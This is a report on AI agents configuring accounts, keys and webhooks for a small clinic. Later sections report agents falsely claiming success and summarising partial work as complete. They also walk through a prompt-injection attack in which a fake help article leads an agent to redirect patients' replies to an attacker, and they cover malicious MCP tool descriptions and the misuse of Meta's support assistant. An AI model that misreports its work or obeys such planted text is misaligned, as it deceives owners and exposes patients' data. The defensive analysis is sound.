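The design's safety proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The hardest to meet may be that every key is requested, delivered and used through the broker. An agent that signs up in a browser can read a new key off the page before it reaches the broker. Cloudinary sends the key and its secret to whoever made the request, so the broker would have to make the request itself. The provider must also be able to confirm whether an interrupted request succeeded. Zhu and Wang exclude providers that can't meet these conditions, which might rule out several companies a small clinic uses.

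### Keys in a file and keys in a vault

By contrast, Stripe's command-line tool gives the agent keys it can use directly. The tool fetches credentials from each provider and stores encrypted copies, one in the project's folder and one online with Stripe. It also writes the keys unencrypted to a text file called .env, where programs commonly look for their settings. The tool makes this file readable only by the user's account, but a coding agent often runs under that account and can then read it too.

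The danger of a key depends on what it gives access to. Steel's *Stripe Projects* describes a key limited to one project at Steel, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Daytona, which rents out isolated computing environments, tells customers that an agent with its key has "full access", including running commands and managing storage. Both keys are saved in the same file, and an owner who doesn't read each provider's documentation could easily assume they are equally harmless.

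A broker would keep the keys from the agent, but the booking software would have to send every reminder through the broker, so reminders would stop if it stopped working. Speed shouldn't be a problem, since a complete sequence of checks typically took about two milliseconds in Zhu and Wang's tests, not counting network and storage delays. The clinic would probably have to pay another company to run the broker.

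That company would hold keys for many customers, which would make it an attractive target. In a separate breach at Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, attackers used a previously unknown flaw to steal customers' keys. They ran up about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. A broker would hold similar keys, although Railway itself isn't one.

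For the clinic, it might be enough to keep the token away from the agent during setup. Meta could send the token straight to the booking software and send the agent only a confirmation, so the agent would have no copy to misuse later. The booking software could then send reminders without a broker, which would be another part that could fail every morning. Someone could still steal the token from the booking software and use it. Stripe's tool doesn't work this way yet. It leaves the user to copy keys into the live service's settings, and a busy owner will probably ask the agent to do it.

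### What remains after the job

Setup can leave behind more than the clinic needs. The agent may have opened an account with one hosting company, hit a problem and moved to another. It may have created a test token and then a second one for the real number. Nobody has a reason to look for these once the reminders are working, and the obvious ways of tidying up often don't remove them:

| What remains | What doesn't end it | What does |
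|---|---|---|
| The booking software's permanent WhatsApp token | Switching the agent's scope back to Read | Revoking the token at Meta |
| A working key in the .env file | Deleting the file | Replacing the key with Stripe's "rotate" command, or having the provider cancel it |
| Stripe's link to a provider account | Finishing the project | Removing the link explicitly |
| A webhook at Meta | Shutting down the program that received the data | Deleting the subscription at Meta |
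| A free account that the clinic doesn't use | Disconnecting the agent | Closing the account with the provider |

Stripe's link can serve new projects under the same Stripe login. If an owner approves access to her Cloudflare account in May, a different agent may use the same approval in November. Removing a service through the tool shuts down the resource but leaves the old credentials in the local files. These copies are harmless if the provider has cancelled the key, but they make it harder to tell which keys still work.

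A forgotten webhook can be worse than a forgotten account. Suppose the clinic changes its booking software and lets the old domain name lapse, but nobody deletes the webhook at Meta. Someone else could register the domain and run a program at the old address. Meta verifies an address when a customer sets it up, and the new owner wouldn't need to repeat that setup. Patients' replies could then go to a stranger, even though every setting was correct when the agent entered it.

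Some evidence suggests that organisations already have trouble keeping track of machine credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in large organisations, which found 144 for every human identity. They also cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. A shared key is hard to retire because cancelling it for one agent cuts off everything else that uses it. But neither figure counts credentials that are no longer needed, and both describe organisations much larger than the clinic. A small firm with six keys may manage them well or may not know they exist.

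### Expiry, inventory and revocation

Expiry is the only one of these remedies that works when everyone has forgotten about the key. But it also cuts off keys still in use, such as the 60-day WhatsApp token that nobody refreshes. Automatic renewal avoids this. On AWS, a program on a machine with a role gets temporary credentials and can get new ones for as long as the machine has the role. A thief who copies the credentials can use them only until they expire. The clinic could get a similar benefit if the booking software renewed its own token and alerted the owner when a renewal failed.

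Expiry suits some items better than others. A test token could expire after a day, and the agent's own access after an afternoon. A webhook that expired without warning would lose patients' messages, so it would be better to ask the owner each year whether she still needs it. A provider could also close free accounts that nobody has ever used, as Cloudinary does with accounts their owners haven't verified.

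Everything else needs an inventory. Stripe's "status" command lists the provider accounts and resources in a project, but it won't show a token that the agent created at Meta. When the agent finishes, it could write a list giving each item's provider, role, expiry date and the program that uses it. This takes almost no extra work. But the list relies on the agent's own records, and an agent that created two tokens after a timeout may have a record of only one. The owner should therefore compare the list with what each provider shows.

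Logs don't always make up for a missing inventory. AWS records no separate entry when someone uses PassRole, so to find out which role a machine received, an administrator has to find the log entry for the machine's creation or later modification. This is much harder two years after the setup than on the same day.

When a key is revoked, any access created with it has to be revoked too. If the agent used an admin token to create a second system user with its own token, cancelling the admin token may leave the new one working. In Zhu and Wang's design, the broker tracks which access was created with each key and disables everything that depended on a revoked key. Without a broker, the owner needs that information in her inventory.

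Speed matters if a key has leaked. Stripe advises users who accidentally upload their .env file to a shared code repository to replace the keys immediately, before cleaning up the repository's history. In a routine replacement, the owner can create the new token, put it in the booking software, check that a reminder goes out, and then revoke the old one. If something else at the clinic then stops working, it was probably using the old token too.

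## Errors on other companies' systems and how they are repaired

Many setup errors give the owner no warning, unlike a leaked token that the owner knows to replace. The provider accepts the agent's request, and the clinic discovers the mistake weeks later, from a bill or when patients start missing appointments. The error is on a system that belongs to Meta or Cloudflare, and the clinic may not be able to correct it there.

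### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong value that the provider has no reason to reject. Suppose the clinic moved two years ago, and the agent copies its old telephone number from an outdated web page into the reminder: "Call us on this number to reschedule." The old number has the right number of digits, so Meta approves the template, and patients call a stranger. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, includes similar traps in AutomationBench, a test for agents. In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to record a sale to Meridian Corp in a customer database that also lists Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. It must also convert the price using a spreadsheet that contains both an old exchange rate and the current one. The clinic can correct a wrong value itself once it notices, though Meta may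 have to approve the new wording and nobody can take back the reminders already sent.

A setup can also stop halfway, even when every step the agent completed was correct. If the agent registers the clinic's number and then loses its connection before it configures the webhook, patients can write to the number but nobody at the clinic will see their messages. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a similar fault in agents that run to the end. Given 12 emails or eight sales leads to process, models frequently handled some of them correctly and then summarised the job as if they had done them all. The clinic can usually complete or remove a half-finished setup without the provider's help if it knows which steps are missing.

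Duplicates often follow a timeout, when a program gives up waiting for a reply. For example, the agent orders a paid plan from a hosting company, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent orders again, leaving the clinic with two plans. Duplicates can be hard to spot. In one simulated task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), an agent put a $15.50 checkout through twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and it had used the right tools in the right order. The only sign of the second purchase was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155. The clinic can delete a duplicate token or template itself, but only the provider can refund a duplicate purchase.

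Some errors break a provider's rules. An agent that fails to open an account might try again with a second email address and then a third, which looks to the provider like someone collecting free accounts. Another agent might test the reminder on real patients who never opted in, and some of them might report it as spam. If the provider suspends the account, the clinic loses everything that runs on it, including anything that worked before the agent started. Only the provider can lift the suspension, and an agent that opens another account to get around it will make the clinic's appeal harder.

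The agent may also report success when it has failed. Shepard and Salimans found that this happened in 72% of failures by Claude Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Gemini. Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 9.9% of the tasks, so at most about 13% of its reports of success were true. The tasks were deliberately hard, and the share of true reports should be much higher for an agent that completes more of them. A false report leaves nothing to undo, but it hides other errors, since an owner who is told that the reminders are working won't look for a missing webhook.

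### How small error rates add up

Setup has many steps, so an agent that rarely gets any single step wrong can still get the whole job wrong fairly often. The clinic's WhatsApp setup has about twelve steps: create the account, add the number, request the code, submit the code, register the number, submit the template, set the webhook address, choose which events to receive, create the system user, give it access to the accounts, generate its token, and put the token into the booking software.

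If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of getting all twelve right is 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 78%. So about 22 clinics in 100 would have at least one error. At 99.5% per step, about 94 clinics in 100 would have no errors. To set up 99 clinics in 100 without an error, the agent would have to get about 99.92% of steps right, or make about one mistake in every 1,200 steps.

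This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never catches its own mistakes. In practice, an agent that misreads the clinic's name may repeat the mistake in the account, the display name and the template. When errors cluster like this, more than 78% of runs would be free of error at the same average of 98% per step, but a bad run would contain several errors. If the agent noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, each step would effectively be 99% reliable, and about 89% of runs would end without an error.

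In Banerjee and colleagues' results, the best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to fail the same tasks each time. It passed an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have passed about 63% of them all three times, but it did so for 78%. An owner whose agent has failed at a setup therefore shouldn't expect too much from running the same agent again.

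Agents also seem to put little effort into recovering from mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, reports that every model it analyzed spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair.

### What benchmarks of business software show

Account setup is hard to test on live services because each attempt would create real accounts. The closest benchmarks have agents change records and settings in business software. CRM-Agent-Bench, which Banerjee and colleagues built at Salesforce, simulates systems for managing customers. EnterpriseOps-Gym uses ServiceNow, which companies use to run their IT support. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on its IT-service tasks. Each task in AutomationBench involves several of 47 simulated applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases.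 In OSWorld 2.0, agents operate desktop programs and copies of websites from screenshots. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a slightly newer result on that benchmark.

*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is an older benchmark whose tasks are closer to setup. Its 300 tasks come from interviews with Salesforce users, including administrators. One task is to add a field to sales records and make it visible only to marketing users, and another is to define what happens when a manager approves or rejects a deal.

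| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench (October 2026) | 555 | Passing every check set for the task, on actions, replies and final records | 83.6% | Checked in 165 tasks, where a violation fails the task |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, IT-service tasks | 103 of 1,150 | Correct final state of the database | 48.5% | Esakkiraja and colleagues report no separate count |
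| AutomationBench | Over 600 in the private test set | Passing every check on the final state | 56.3% in November 2026 | Checks for specific unwanted actions, which fail the task |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Passing every check on the final state | 21.2% | Checked in some tasks and reported separately |
| SCUBA (September 2025) | 300 | Passing rule-based checks of the result | 39%, or 50% with human demonstrations | Dai and colleagues describe no such count |

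The best results range from 21% to 84%, mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Shepard and Salimans made their tasks harder until models struggled, by adding irrelevant data, similar names and rules hidden in an inbox. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 1.5% of the benchmark's tasks but 97% of a separate set with simple, explicit instructions. When Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which functions to call, even small models scored around 80% to 100% on the hard tasks.

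Setup falls between these two extremes. Meta's guide is like the hints because it lists the steps and the function for each. But it can't include facts about the clinic, such as which of two similar business records is current or that the clinic's telephone number has changed. The agent has to find these facts in the clinic's own files or ask. AutomationBench doesn't let agents ask questions, so it probably makes them look worse than they would with an owner who could answer. OSWorld 2.0 provides a simulated user, but its analysis still lists guessing instead of asking among the common failures.

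Models are also improving quickly. The best score on AutomationBench rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to 56.3% in November. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks in June, at an average cost of about $72 per task. Qwen-CUA-Max completed 21.2% in August, a difference of less than one task out of 108. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. A clinic might therefore do better to have its agent set up the WhatsApp account one day and the hosting another, rather than everything at once.

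Some failures come from the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Esakkiraja and colleagues had an AI system revise the harness for EnterpriseOps-Gym while leaving the model unchanged. GPT-5.5's score rose from 37.8% to 48.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 23.3% to 43.7%. The models had kept sending requests with certain empty fields, which the server rejected, so the new harness removed empty fields before sending each request. The system used some of the tasks to make these changes, but GPT-5.4 also gained 15.1 percentage points on tasks the system hadn't used. A provider could prevent such errors for every customer's agent by making its own server more tolerant of empty fields.

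An agent's success also depends on how it accesses the software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (which stores and manages program code) and ERPNext (which handles accounts and stock). Agents limited to the tools of an MCP server completed 33% to 39% of the tasks. Agents that used the ordinary web pages completed 69% to 80%, and agents that wrote their own API requests completed 73% to 79%. The MCP agents mostly failed because the servers, which volunteers and small developers had published, lacked the tools for many tasks. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no ordering tool, so it filed a support ticket that nobody had intended and that support staff would have to handle.

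Meta's server might do better than these results, since Meta can provide a tool for every step it wants agents to perform. Agents with free access to the API completed about twice as many tasks as those with a fixed list of tools, but free access conflicts with least privilege, because an agent that can send any request can do damage that no tool on the list would allow. Bechard and colleagues measured completion and cost, but not damage.

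### How often agents do something they shouldn't

CRM-Agent-Bench gives a rough idea of how often agents cause harm while doing a task. 165 of its tasks include checks for forbidden actions or for changes to records that the agent should leave alone. Across 16 systems, agents failed at least one of these checks in 8.8% of attempts. When the actual work is counted too, they failed at least one requirement in 33.2% of attempts. Most failures were therefore cases where the agent didn't finish the job properly, which are easier to repair than a change to someone else's record.

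The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of AutomationBench and counts what it calls guardrail violations. Esakkiraja and colleagues explain that a violation reduces the score for that task to zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon achieved 94% of the tasks' objectives but scored 79.3% once violations were counted. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average of 0.55 violations per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5, though a single task can contain several. A low count isn't always a good sign, because an agent that does very little will rarely do anything forbidden. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, averaged 0.00 violations.

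OSWorld 2.0 describes two side effects in more detail. An agent asked to upload a project to GitLab did so, but it also uploaded a secret API key from the project's .env file. Stripe's tool writes the clinic's keys to a file with the same name, so an agent that puts the message-handling program online could upload them by mistake too. In the other case, an agent noticed that a computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Neither agent was trying to do harm.

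All of these tests used simulated or isolated systems, where mistakes do no real harm. Mistakes on real services can be more serious, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The benchmarks also provide little evidence of whether a person would do better. OSWorld 2.0 and SCUBA had people work through the tasks to confirm that they could be done, not to measure how often an ordinary administrator gets them wrong.

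### Do models configure cloud services less securely than people?

Cloud configuration is the only area here with a direct comparison. A company can describe its machines, storage and access rules in a text file, and a program such as Terraform then creates them. If the clinic's agent writes a file that makes a storage folder public, anyone can open the staff photographs or more sensitive files in it once Terraform has run. Security scanners can read the file and flag such settings before Terraform runs.

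In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 files written by AI models and 634 written by people, taken from three public collections. Shaw counted the findings per resource, such as a machine or storage folder, in each file. Small files had more findings per resource regardless of who wrote them, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human ones. All nine models tested, which came from six companies and some of which were run with different reasoning settings, fell within that range.

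The gap between models and people was widest in the smallest files. Models had 4.9 times as many findings as people in files with one resource, but only 1.4 times as many in files with 20 or more, a difference that could be due to chance. The wider gap is the relevant one for the clinic, which needs only a storage folder and perhaps one small program.

The main objection to Shaw's comparison is that 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a machine that accepts remote logins from the internet. A model that complies is following instructions, and an engineer might have done the same. Shaw acknowledges this and repeats the comparison without those prompts. The models still had 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings as people, or 2.5 to 4.2 times when an outside auditor decided which prompts to leave out. Only 15 prompts left security entirely to the model. Shaw considers these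 too few to show what models do by default, and the results for that group differ considerably between the original sorting of the prompts and the auditor's.

The models did worse than people in this study, but the comparison favours the people in some ways. The people had published their files in collections of reference and production-style examples, and may have revised them several times. The models had one attempt and couldn't run a scanner and fix what it found, and only some of their prompts included instructions about security. Shaw also adds up the findings of all three scanners, so one flaw can count more than once. A finding is a setting that breaks a scanner's rule, and many such settings never lead to a break-in. Above all, the people were presumably engineers, so the clinic's owner can't tell from Shaw's results whether her agent would do worse than she would.

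Better instructions can make a large difference. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on writing Amazon cloud configurations. The prompts gave no security guidance, basic guidance or a detailed list of the rules used by the scanners that checked the results. Of 134 files from Claude Opus 4, the number that passed a scanner called Trivy rose from 4 with no guidance to 102 with basic guidance and 124 with the detailed list. The number that passed a stricter scanner, Checkov, rose from 0 to 31. But the detailed list didn't help every model. With GPT-5.4, 51 files passed Trivy with basic guidance and only 24 with the list, and the four smaller models hardly improved.

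Vargas and colleagues didn't test human-written files, so their study can't show how those would compare. It does show that much of the problem is avoidable. The clinic's owner can't be expected to know Trivy's rules, but the agent's maker could include them in the agent's instructions, and a hosting company could scan each file before acting on it.

### Catching errors before and during setup

A preview shows what a change would do without making it. Terraform's "plan" command compares a file with what already exists and lists everything the file would create, change or delete. Vargas and colleagues ran it on 2,132 files that had passed a format check. The command failed on 413 of them, about one in five, usually because the file needed a value that nobody had supplied. Without the preview, those errors would have appeared only when someone tried to use the files.

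If a provider offers no preview, the agent can make a simple one by reading the current settings and listing the new value next to each. For the clinic, one line might show the webhook address changing from the booking software's address to a new one. The owner may recognise the old address and stop the change. A preview can't show that a plausible value is wrong, so the old telephone number would look normal on the list unless someone at the clinic read it.

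Request keys, which programmers call idempotency keys, prevent duplicates after a timeout, as the reference numbers in Zhu and Wang's broker do. The agent's software sends a unique string of characters with the order for the hosting plan, and the hosting company stores the string with the result. If the software resends the order with the same string, the company returns the first result, so the clinic gets only one plan.

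A request key prevents duplicates only if the provider supports it and the software reuses the same key for each retry. An agent that writes a fresh request after each failure may generate a new key and get a second plan, so letting the tool handle retries is safer than leaving them to the model. Some items, such as domain names, don't need a key because the same one can't be registered twice. If a provider doesn't offer request keys, the agent should wait a little, since the original request may still be going through, and then check whether the item exists before trying again.

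Reading settings back is the easiest way to guard against a false report of success. After each change, the agent asks the provider for the current value and compares it with what the owner wanted. This catches a setting that the provider never saved, or a list that the agent only half completed. But if the agent misunderstood the owner, the check will pass even though the setting is wrong, so the clinic also needs to test the whole system. The receptionist could book a fake appointment for herself in the booking software, wait for the reminder, reply to it, and check that the reply appears where the staff will see it. This tests the number, template, token and webhook together.

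*World of Workflows* (2026) starts from the observation that agents have trouble predicting the effects of their actions in company systems. It compares agents that see only a tool's reply with agents that also get a record of everything that changed. Such a record could help with the clinic's reminder. If the agent edits the template and Meta moves it into the more expensive marketing category, a reply of "success" is accurate but omits the category change, which the owner would most want to know about.

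A test environment lets the agent make mistakes where they do no harm. Meta offers a free test number for messages, and Salesforce offers practice copies of its system, which Dai and colleagues used for SCUBA. But a test environment always leaves something out. Meta's test number, for example, leaves out billing. The agent also must not be able to find the key to the live system while it works in the test one, or the test environment won't protect the clinic much.

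### Undoing errors afterwards

The clinic can restore an old setting only if it knows what the setting was. Dai and colleagues faced this problem with SCUBA, because fully resetting a Salesforce practice system would have meant creating a new one for every test. Instead, they downloaded the system's configuration files at the start, compared them with the current files after each run, and restored any the agent had changed. The clinic's agent could likewise save a copy of the WhatsApp and domain settings before changing them.

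For each task, Dai and colleagues knew which settings an agent should change and restored only those, so any unexpected change could remain. Restoring a saved copy of every setting would avoid this, but it couldn't bring back messages that patients had already sent to the wrong address. The copy also shouldn't contain secret keys, because they would make it worth stealing.

An activity log can help the clinic find an unexpected change, but it needs to record the time, the setting, its old and new values, and whether a person or an agent made the change. Meta logs tool calls on its WhatsApp server, but a list of calls may not be enough to reverse them. If the old value is missing, the owner can see that the agent changed the webhook on Tuesday but not what to change it back to. She also can't separate the agent's changes from those her receptionist made the same afternoon unless the log identifies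 who made each one.

The clinic should also keep its own copy of the log. If the provider suspends the account, the owner may lose access to the provider's records when she needs them for an appeal. A log showing that one agent retried a failed sign-up three times in two minutes might persuade the provider that nobody was collecting free accounts.

Some actions can't be undone and need a compensating step, a new action that offsets the effects of the old one. Suppose the booking software goes live with the date and month in the wrong order, and 40 patients get a reminder for the wrong day. The clinic can't recall the messages, but it can send a correction. Like the reminder, the correction will usually have to be a template. If Meta takes too long to approve it, the receptionist will have to call all 40 patients. The agent can avoid this delay by submitting a general correction template during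 setup.

The agent should also leave anything irreversible until the reversible steps have worked, so that a failure halfway does as little damage as possible. It could draft the template, set up the webhook and test both with Meta's test number before it buys a domain for the long term or registers the clinic's real number. The first live reminders could go to five patients whom the receptionist can easily call, and the rest could follow the next day.

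## Malicious instructions met during setup

An outsider can also cause a setup error deliberately by writing text that the agent will read. In a prompt injection, this text contains an instruction that the agent follows as if its user had given it. Google (2026) explains why this happens in guidance for developers who offer website functions to agents in a browser. A language model receives the user's request, its other instructions and everything it has read as a single sequence of text, so it cannot reliably tell what the user typed from what a web page contained. Some models have extra protections, but Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model.

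This matters more in setup than in most agent work, because the agent reads web pages while it holds permission to change where messages go and who can use an account. It also has a lot to read:

- Help pages and documentation, some of them on sites that neither the clinic nor the provider runs.
- Error messages, which can repeat text that somebody else entered.
- Email, because many providers send their verification links there. Anyone can write to the clinic's address.
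- Webhook data. The clinic prints its phone number on its website, and whatever a stranger sends to that number on WhatsApp arrives as webhook data.

Meta's companion server brings documentation, errors and webhook settings into one session, which Lieberman presents as a convenience. This also means that one model, with one set of permissions, reads all three.

### From a help page to a stranger's server

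Suppose patients' replies aren't reaching the clinic's booking software, and the owner asks her agent to find out why and fix it. An attack could go like this:

1. The agent searches the web and finds what looks like a help article from the company that makes the booking software. An attacker wrote it, copying most of it from the real article.
2. The article gives an address on the attacker's server as the place where WhatsApp should send replies.
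3. The agent enters this address as the webhook's callback URL. The owner is an administrator of the app and has signed the terms, so the request passes Meta's checks. The attacker's server responds correctly when Meta verifies the address.
4. Patients' replies go to the attacker, with their names and phone numbers. A careful attacker forwards a copy to the booking software, so the receptionist sees the replies too.

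The agent then reports that it has fixed the problem, and as far as anyone at the clinic can tell, it has. A test with a fake appointment would work. The change would appear in Meta's log, but it would look like any other change the owner's agent had made, so somebody would have to read the address and notice that it was wrong.

The article can mislead the agent without containing anything that looks like a command. The owner asked for the right address and the article supplied one, so a model that ignored every instruction on a web page could still accept a false address. Zhou and Zhang draw a more useful distinction between information that may influence a decision and a source that has the authority to make it. The agent may learn from a web page what a callback URL is, but the page has no authority over who receives patients' messages, however reasonable its advice sounds.

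### Meta's advice on untrusted input

In its June 2026 guide to connecting agents, Meta tells users not to give write or manage scopes to agents that process untrusted input, such as webhook payloads (the data that a webhook delivers), documents, web pages and data from other tools. Setup normally involves both these scopes and untrusted input. Even the server that the guide introduces can both configure webhooks and search documentation.

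An agent could follow the advice for part of the job. Meta says that malicious instructions come from the content an agent processes, not from Meta's server, so it apparently considers its own documentation safe. An agent could hold the Manage scope without breaking the rule if it read only this documentation and checked the webhook's status without opening any messages. But Meta's documentation doesn't include the address the booking software uses. The agent has to get that from the software's maker, a hosting company or the owner, and the first two probably publish it on a web page.

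The advice fits an agent that runs after setup much better. An agent that answers patients' messages reads whatever strangers send it and has no reason to change a webhook. The clinic should therefore not let the setup agent take over the messages with its permissions intact, although keeping the same agent would be easiest.

### Ways to keep reading and writing apart

Agent makers could split setup between two agents. One would read web pages and messages but have no permissions, and the other would hold the Manage scope but never see that material. The split achieves little if the first agent passes on free text, because the text can include the malicious instruction. A safer method is for the first agent to fill in a short form that states which setting is wrong and which of several known causes applies. The form leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but an address field could still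 contain the attacker's address. A clinic without technical staff is also unlikely to build this system itself.

Restricting the agent to approved sources is simpler. If it could open only the documentation of Meta, the hosting company and the booking software's maker, it would not have found the false article. But this doesn't cover emails or patients' messages, and an approved site may have a forum where anyone can post. The official pages may also lack the answer, which is often why people search the wider web.

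Fixed destinations would work even if the attacker controlled everything the agent believed. Before the agent starts reading, the owner states where replies may go, and Meta refuses any other address. ToolFence, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly checks where the sensitive values in a request came from, so its rules could accept an address that the owner typed and reject one that the agent found on a web page. If the address doesn't exist yet because the agent still has to put a program online, the owner could approve a domain instead. This should be the clinic's own domain, because many hosting companies give all their customers addresses under one shared domain, and an attacker can open an account there too.

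Fixed destinations protect only the settings that somebody has thought to restrict. A rule about callback URLs does not stop an instruction to add a new administrator, so the provider would also need similar rules for roles, payment details and recovery email addresses.

Short-lived write access helps less against this attack than against a forgotten permission. The agent reads most of its unfamiliar material during the same two hours when it needs to make changes, and a webhook it creates in that time remains after the permission expires. Expiry does protect the clinic against a hostile message that arrives the following week.

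Google (2026) also suggests a "critic", a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's original request before it goes ahead. A critic could easily catch an agent that tried to add an administrator when the owner had asked it to repair a webhook. The false help article would be harder to catch, because changing the callback URL is a sensible way to carry out her request. The critic would need the correct address, and if the agent's maker can supply that, ordinary software can check the proposed address against it without a model. Google also suggests using a critic to keep personal data out of requests that don't need it, which would help if the agent met an instruction to include a patient list in a support ticket.

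For the clinic, fixed destinations and approved sources look like the best combination, and neither depends on the model recognising an attack. Perhaps the owner should also confirm any new address.

### What a low success rate means

Google says developers should routinely test their agents against injection because both agents and attack techniques keep changing. These tests usually measure a success rate, the share of attacks that worked. The same agent can get very different rates depending on how many attempts the testers had, whether they could adapt their text after a failure, and whether the maker's other safeguards were switched on. Testers also have to decide what counts as success. For example, an agent that tries to change a webhook but gets an error from Meta has followed the attacker's instruction without doing any harm.

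A low success rate for attacks can also leave each clinic with little risk while a company whose agent serves thousands of clinics still sees some attacks succeed. Suppose, for example, that one setup in 100 meets an attack, that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the agent sets up 50,000 businesses a month. A single owner has a one in 10,000 chance of being successfully attacked, which she might reasonably accept. The company can expect 500 attacks a month, five of them successful, and each success could expose the data of all of a practice's patients.

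Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sent the clinic's agent 100 messages would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it the next time. This can make things worse, because if testers try 100 different texts and one works every time, they will report a rate of 1%, yet an attacker who finds that text can use it on every business with the same agent.

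This is a reason to judge a setup agent mainly by what it could do after a successful attack. If Meta accepts only callback URLs on the clinic's own domain, even an agent that follows every instruction in the help articles it reads can't redirect patients' replies to an attacker's server.

### Counterfeit and altered tools

The agent also reads tool descriptions written by whoever runs each MCP server it connects to. A malicious server can therefore give the agent instructions before the agent opens any web page.

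Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration from more than a year before Meta released its own WhatsApp server. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp MCP server and an untrusted second server, and showed that the untrusted one could attack the agent and extract the user's message history through the trusted connection. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because it protects messages in transit between people, and the agent had legitimate access to the readable text. The demonstration didn't target real users, but it shows that data can leak through a genuine, correctly working server because of something else the user has connected.

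The dental clinic would be in a similar position if its agent were connected to servers for WhatsApp, hosting and image storage at the same time. The owner could connect them one at a time, each in a new session, and disconnect each when its part is finished. This would be slower, and she would have to carry a few details between sessions, but the image-storage server could not influence the agent while the agent was able to change WhatsApp settings.

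An attacker could also publish a counterfeit "WhatsApp setup" server and wait for people to install it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, points out that MCP servers are usually programs that people install on their own computers. A counterfeit installed this way might be able to read the owner's files directly, without misleading any model. Meta's official servers need only a web address, which the owner should copy from Meta's site, not from a search result or her agent's suggestion.

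A server can also change after the owner has approved it. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the security company Elastic, use the term "rug-pull redefinition" for a tool whose description is harmless when the user accepts it and malicious later. They also warn that some users accept tool calls automatically, without looking at the definitions, inputs or results. Such users would not see the change. Not every change is suspicious, because honest providers also add and revise tools.

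Signed definitions would help separate the two. In ETDI, another proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, together with the permissions it needs. An AI application could then refuse an unsigned change and ask the owner about a new version that requires more access. But a signature only identifies who published the tool, and a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious definition. Another system in the survey, AgentBound, limits what the server program can reach, which would keep a counterfeit on the owner's computer away from her other files.

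### When an outsider persuades the provider's agent

All these attacks go through the clinic's own agent, but attackers can also misuse agents that providers run. Meta introduced an AI support assistant in March 2026, partly for people who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts spread on Telegram at the end of May. In a video that attackers posted, someone asks the assistant to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, which the attacker uses to reset the password.

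The attackers took over accounts including the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, dated it to 17 April and gave 31 May as the date of discovery, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The misuse may have gone on for six weeks before Meta noticed.

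Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) may overstate the number of hijacked accounts, because it treats Meta's whole total as hijackings. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the count of 37 users in that state as an upper bound, because some may have been real owners recovering their own accounts. Meta presumably counted the national total the same way.

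The cause is in dispute. Experts told Reuters that the attack was a prompt injection. Meta maintains that the support tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code, which didn't check that the email address given for a password reset matched the one on the account. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its AI, and outsiders can't inspect the code. But its explanation fits the video fairly well, since the attacker made a plain request and the system granted it. Meta's system failed to check whether the attacker had any right to the account. The assistant didn't mistake a stranger's text for its user's instruction, because the attacker was its user.

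A check in ordinary code, which the model can't bypass, would have stopped the attack whether the assistant was deceived or simply followed instructions. Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and promised to fix the email check before restoring the tool. It also began reviewing account recovery on its other platforms.

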